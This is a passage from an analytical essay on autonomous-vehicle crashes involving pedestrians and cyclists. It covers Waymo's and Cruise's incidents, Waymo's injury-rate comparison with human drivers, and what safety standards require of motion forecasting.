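At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and braked before hitting her. The investigators had not determined a probable cause.

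Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds details that are not in the NTSB's account. Waymo wrote that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. At 6 mph, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

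This comparison covers only how quickly the driver reacts, not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. That is one of the questions behind NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asks whether the car drove with appropriate caution.

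Based on Waymo's figures, a slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the collision. The distance needed to brake from speed v to speed u at a constant rate a is (v² − u²)/2a, so braking from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. The speed limit was 15 mph in a zone that ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. If the car had been travelling at that speed, and she had appeared at the same distance from it and moved in the same way, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached her.

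Before the girl came into view, it would have been useful to predict, from the school, the time of day and the people nearby, that a child might come out between the queuing vehicles. Standard displacement-error tests do not reward this, because they score only predictions about road users the sensors have already observed.

A collision in San Francisco in February 2024 also involved a hidden person, this time a cyclist behind a truck. By Waymo's account, its car had stopped at a four-way stop and set off after a large oncoming truck entered the intersection. The cyclist, hidden by the truck until they were close to the car, turned left across its path. The car braked hard but still hit them, causing minor scratches. Other road users often follow a large vehicle through a junction, so the truck's presence would give the planner a reason to wait a moment longer, even without a predicted path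 for the cyclist.

Sometimes another driver causes the injury. The Machine Record reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA about a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. The Waymo car was moving slowly to yield to a pedestrian, and stopped when a parked car pulled out on the other side of the road. That car's driver then began a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The impact threw the bicycle into the front of the stationary Waymo car, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

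If this account is right, the dangerous interaction was between the other driver and the cyclist. A joint model might have forecast it, but the Waymo car had already stopped and could do little more. The federal data on automated vehicles still includes this crash, along with another from the same month. In that crash, described in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo car. It would therefore be misleading to count every federal report that mentions a pedestrian or cyclist as a failure of the automated car.

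The opposite mistake is to analyze only the other driver's action. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco. The Cruise vehicle hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then tried to pull over with the person still underneath. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) lists the collision detection software as the recalled component. Better forecasts of the first impact might have helped a little, but the Cruise vehicle moved again because its software had misjudged what it hit.

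### Injury rates compared with human drivers

Single crashes cannot show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. Waymo itself produced the largest published comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The expected figures are the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas.

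| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. They amount to one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, compared with one per 3 million for human drivers, and one cyclist injury crash per 30 million miles, compared with one per 4 million for human drivers.

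Waymo's crash counts are small but too far below the benchmark to be due to chance. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% Poisson confidence intervals for the reduction are 84% to 97% for pedestrians (seven crashes) and 74% to 94% for cyclists (nine crashes). Waymo reported similar reductions for the 220.6 million miles up to March, three months earlier, of 93% for pedestrians and 84% for cyclists.

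Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require, which cover any crash with an alleged injury. The human benchmark comes from police records and estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operated, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

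Waymo also raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. This correction increases the expected number of crashes by almost half. Without it, human drivers would be expected to have had about 63 pedestrian crashes and 44 cyclist crashes, and Waymo's reductions would be somewhat smaller, at about 89% and 80%, but the conclusion would be the same.

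Other limits are harder to quantify. Waymo acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If its cars drive more at night than other traffic, this biases the comparison against Waymo. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) republished the company's description of two newer studies on how time and place affect crash risk. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This makes it the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes present-day safety, but it does not show whether the cars outperform a sober, attentive driver in a modern car.

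The count includes only crashes where something touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo car pulled out unexpectedly and a cyclist swerved and fell without touching it, the crash would not count. The same rule applies to human drivers, so it does not necessarily favour Waymo, but it excludes some cases where a bad forecast of how someone will react could cause harm.

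Waymo's researchers developed most of the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can check the list of Waymo crashes against federal records. Independent commentators disagree about how much the results show. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is open and that there are better ways to prevent deaths even if the cars prove safer. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

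There is strong evidence of a large reduction in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists in the areas Waymo serves. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three over this distance, which is too few for a precise comparison. The results also provide little evidence about rural roads, snow or other companies' cars.

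### Why the rates cannot credit joint forecasting

An injury rate depends on the whole vehicle and how its operator uses it. Waymo's cars have sensors facing in every direction and do not get tired or drunk. They may keep to speed limits more consistently, leave larger gaps, or brake sooner than people do. Any of these could reduce injuries even if the cars forecast each road user's path separately. In Santa Monica, for example, Waymo attributed the lower impact speed to quick detection and hard braking.

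Jones (2025) reports in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo uses both fast and slow AI systems, alongside other components, to predict how other road users will behave. MotionLM, the joint model discussed earlier, also came from Waymo, but a research paper does not show which model is in the cars. Waymo has not published injury rates comparing joint and marginal forecasts in otherwise identical cars.

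That experiment would require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Waymo's 16 pedestrian and cyclist injury crashes amount to about one per 17 million miles. If cars with marginal forecasts had twice this rate, each version would have to drive roughly 390 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Together, the two versions would drive almost three times the distance in Waymo's data, and a smaller difference would require even more driving. The company would also have to keep using the version it expected to injure more people. Near misses are more common than injuries, so measures such as time to collision could give an earlier answer, though they have the weaknesses described earlier.

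### What rules and standards ask for

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the lack of federal safety standards for automated driving. It recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. The recommendation concerned how companies manage risk, including how they monitor their operators, rather than the accuracy of any one component.

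International rules and standards also avoid setting a limit on displacement error. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a vehicle cutting in from another lane, it defines "preventable" partly by time to collision. The system must avoid the crash if this time is longer than

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

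where v is the closing speed. The first term is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² is just enough, and the second allows for a delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.2 seconds. The regulation applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed, but it still requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, at car speeds of up to 60 km/h.

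UN guidelines for automated driving combine simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service. An accurate predictor can help a manufacturer pass them, but the checks assess how the vehicle behaves.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers of a safety model have to bound, such as how fast someone might travel, how hard they might accelerate or brake, and how long they might take to respond. It leaves the values to developers and regulators. If a developer assumes that a cyclist can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s could cover 12 metres in two seconds. If that cyclist is 11 metres from the car's path, the safety model has to allow for them reaching it, even if the most likely forecast is that they stop, and a predictor with a lower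 average error would not remove this requirement.

ISO 21448, also from 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for a situation they encounter. Developers have to identify the conditions that can trigger such a failure, reduce the risk, and look for dangerous situations they have not thought of. The Tempe crash fits this description closely, because the car reported no sensor or system faults on that trip and the software discarded the woman's past positions as Uber had designed it to. An articulated bus with its front hidden and a pickup towed at an angle are similar triggering conditions.

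None of these documents requires joint forecasts. A developer could use marginal forecasts with cautious assumptions about how road users' movements might combine, provided the vehicle still met the requirements. A developer who uses a joint model still has to show that the car stays safe when road users do something the model did not predict.
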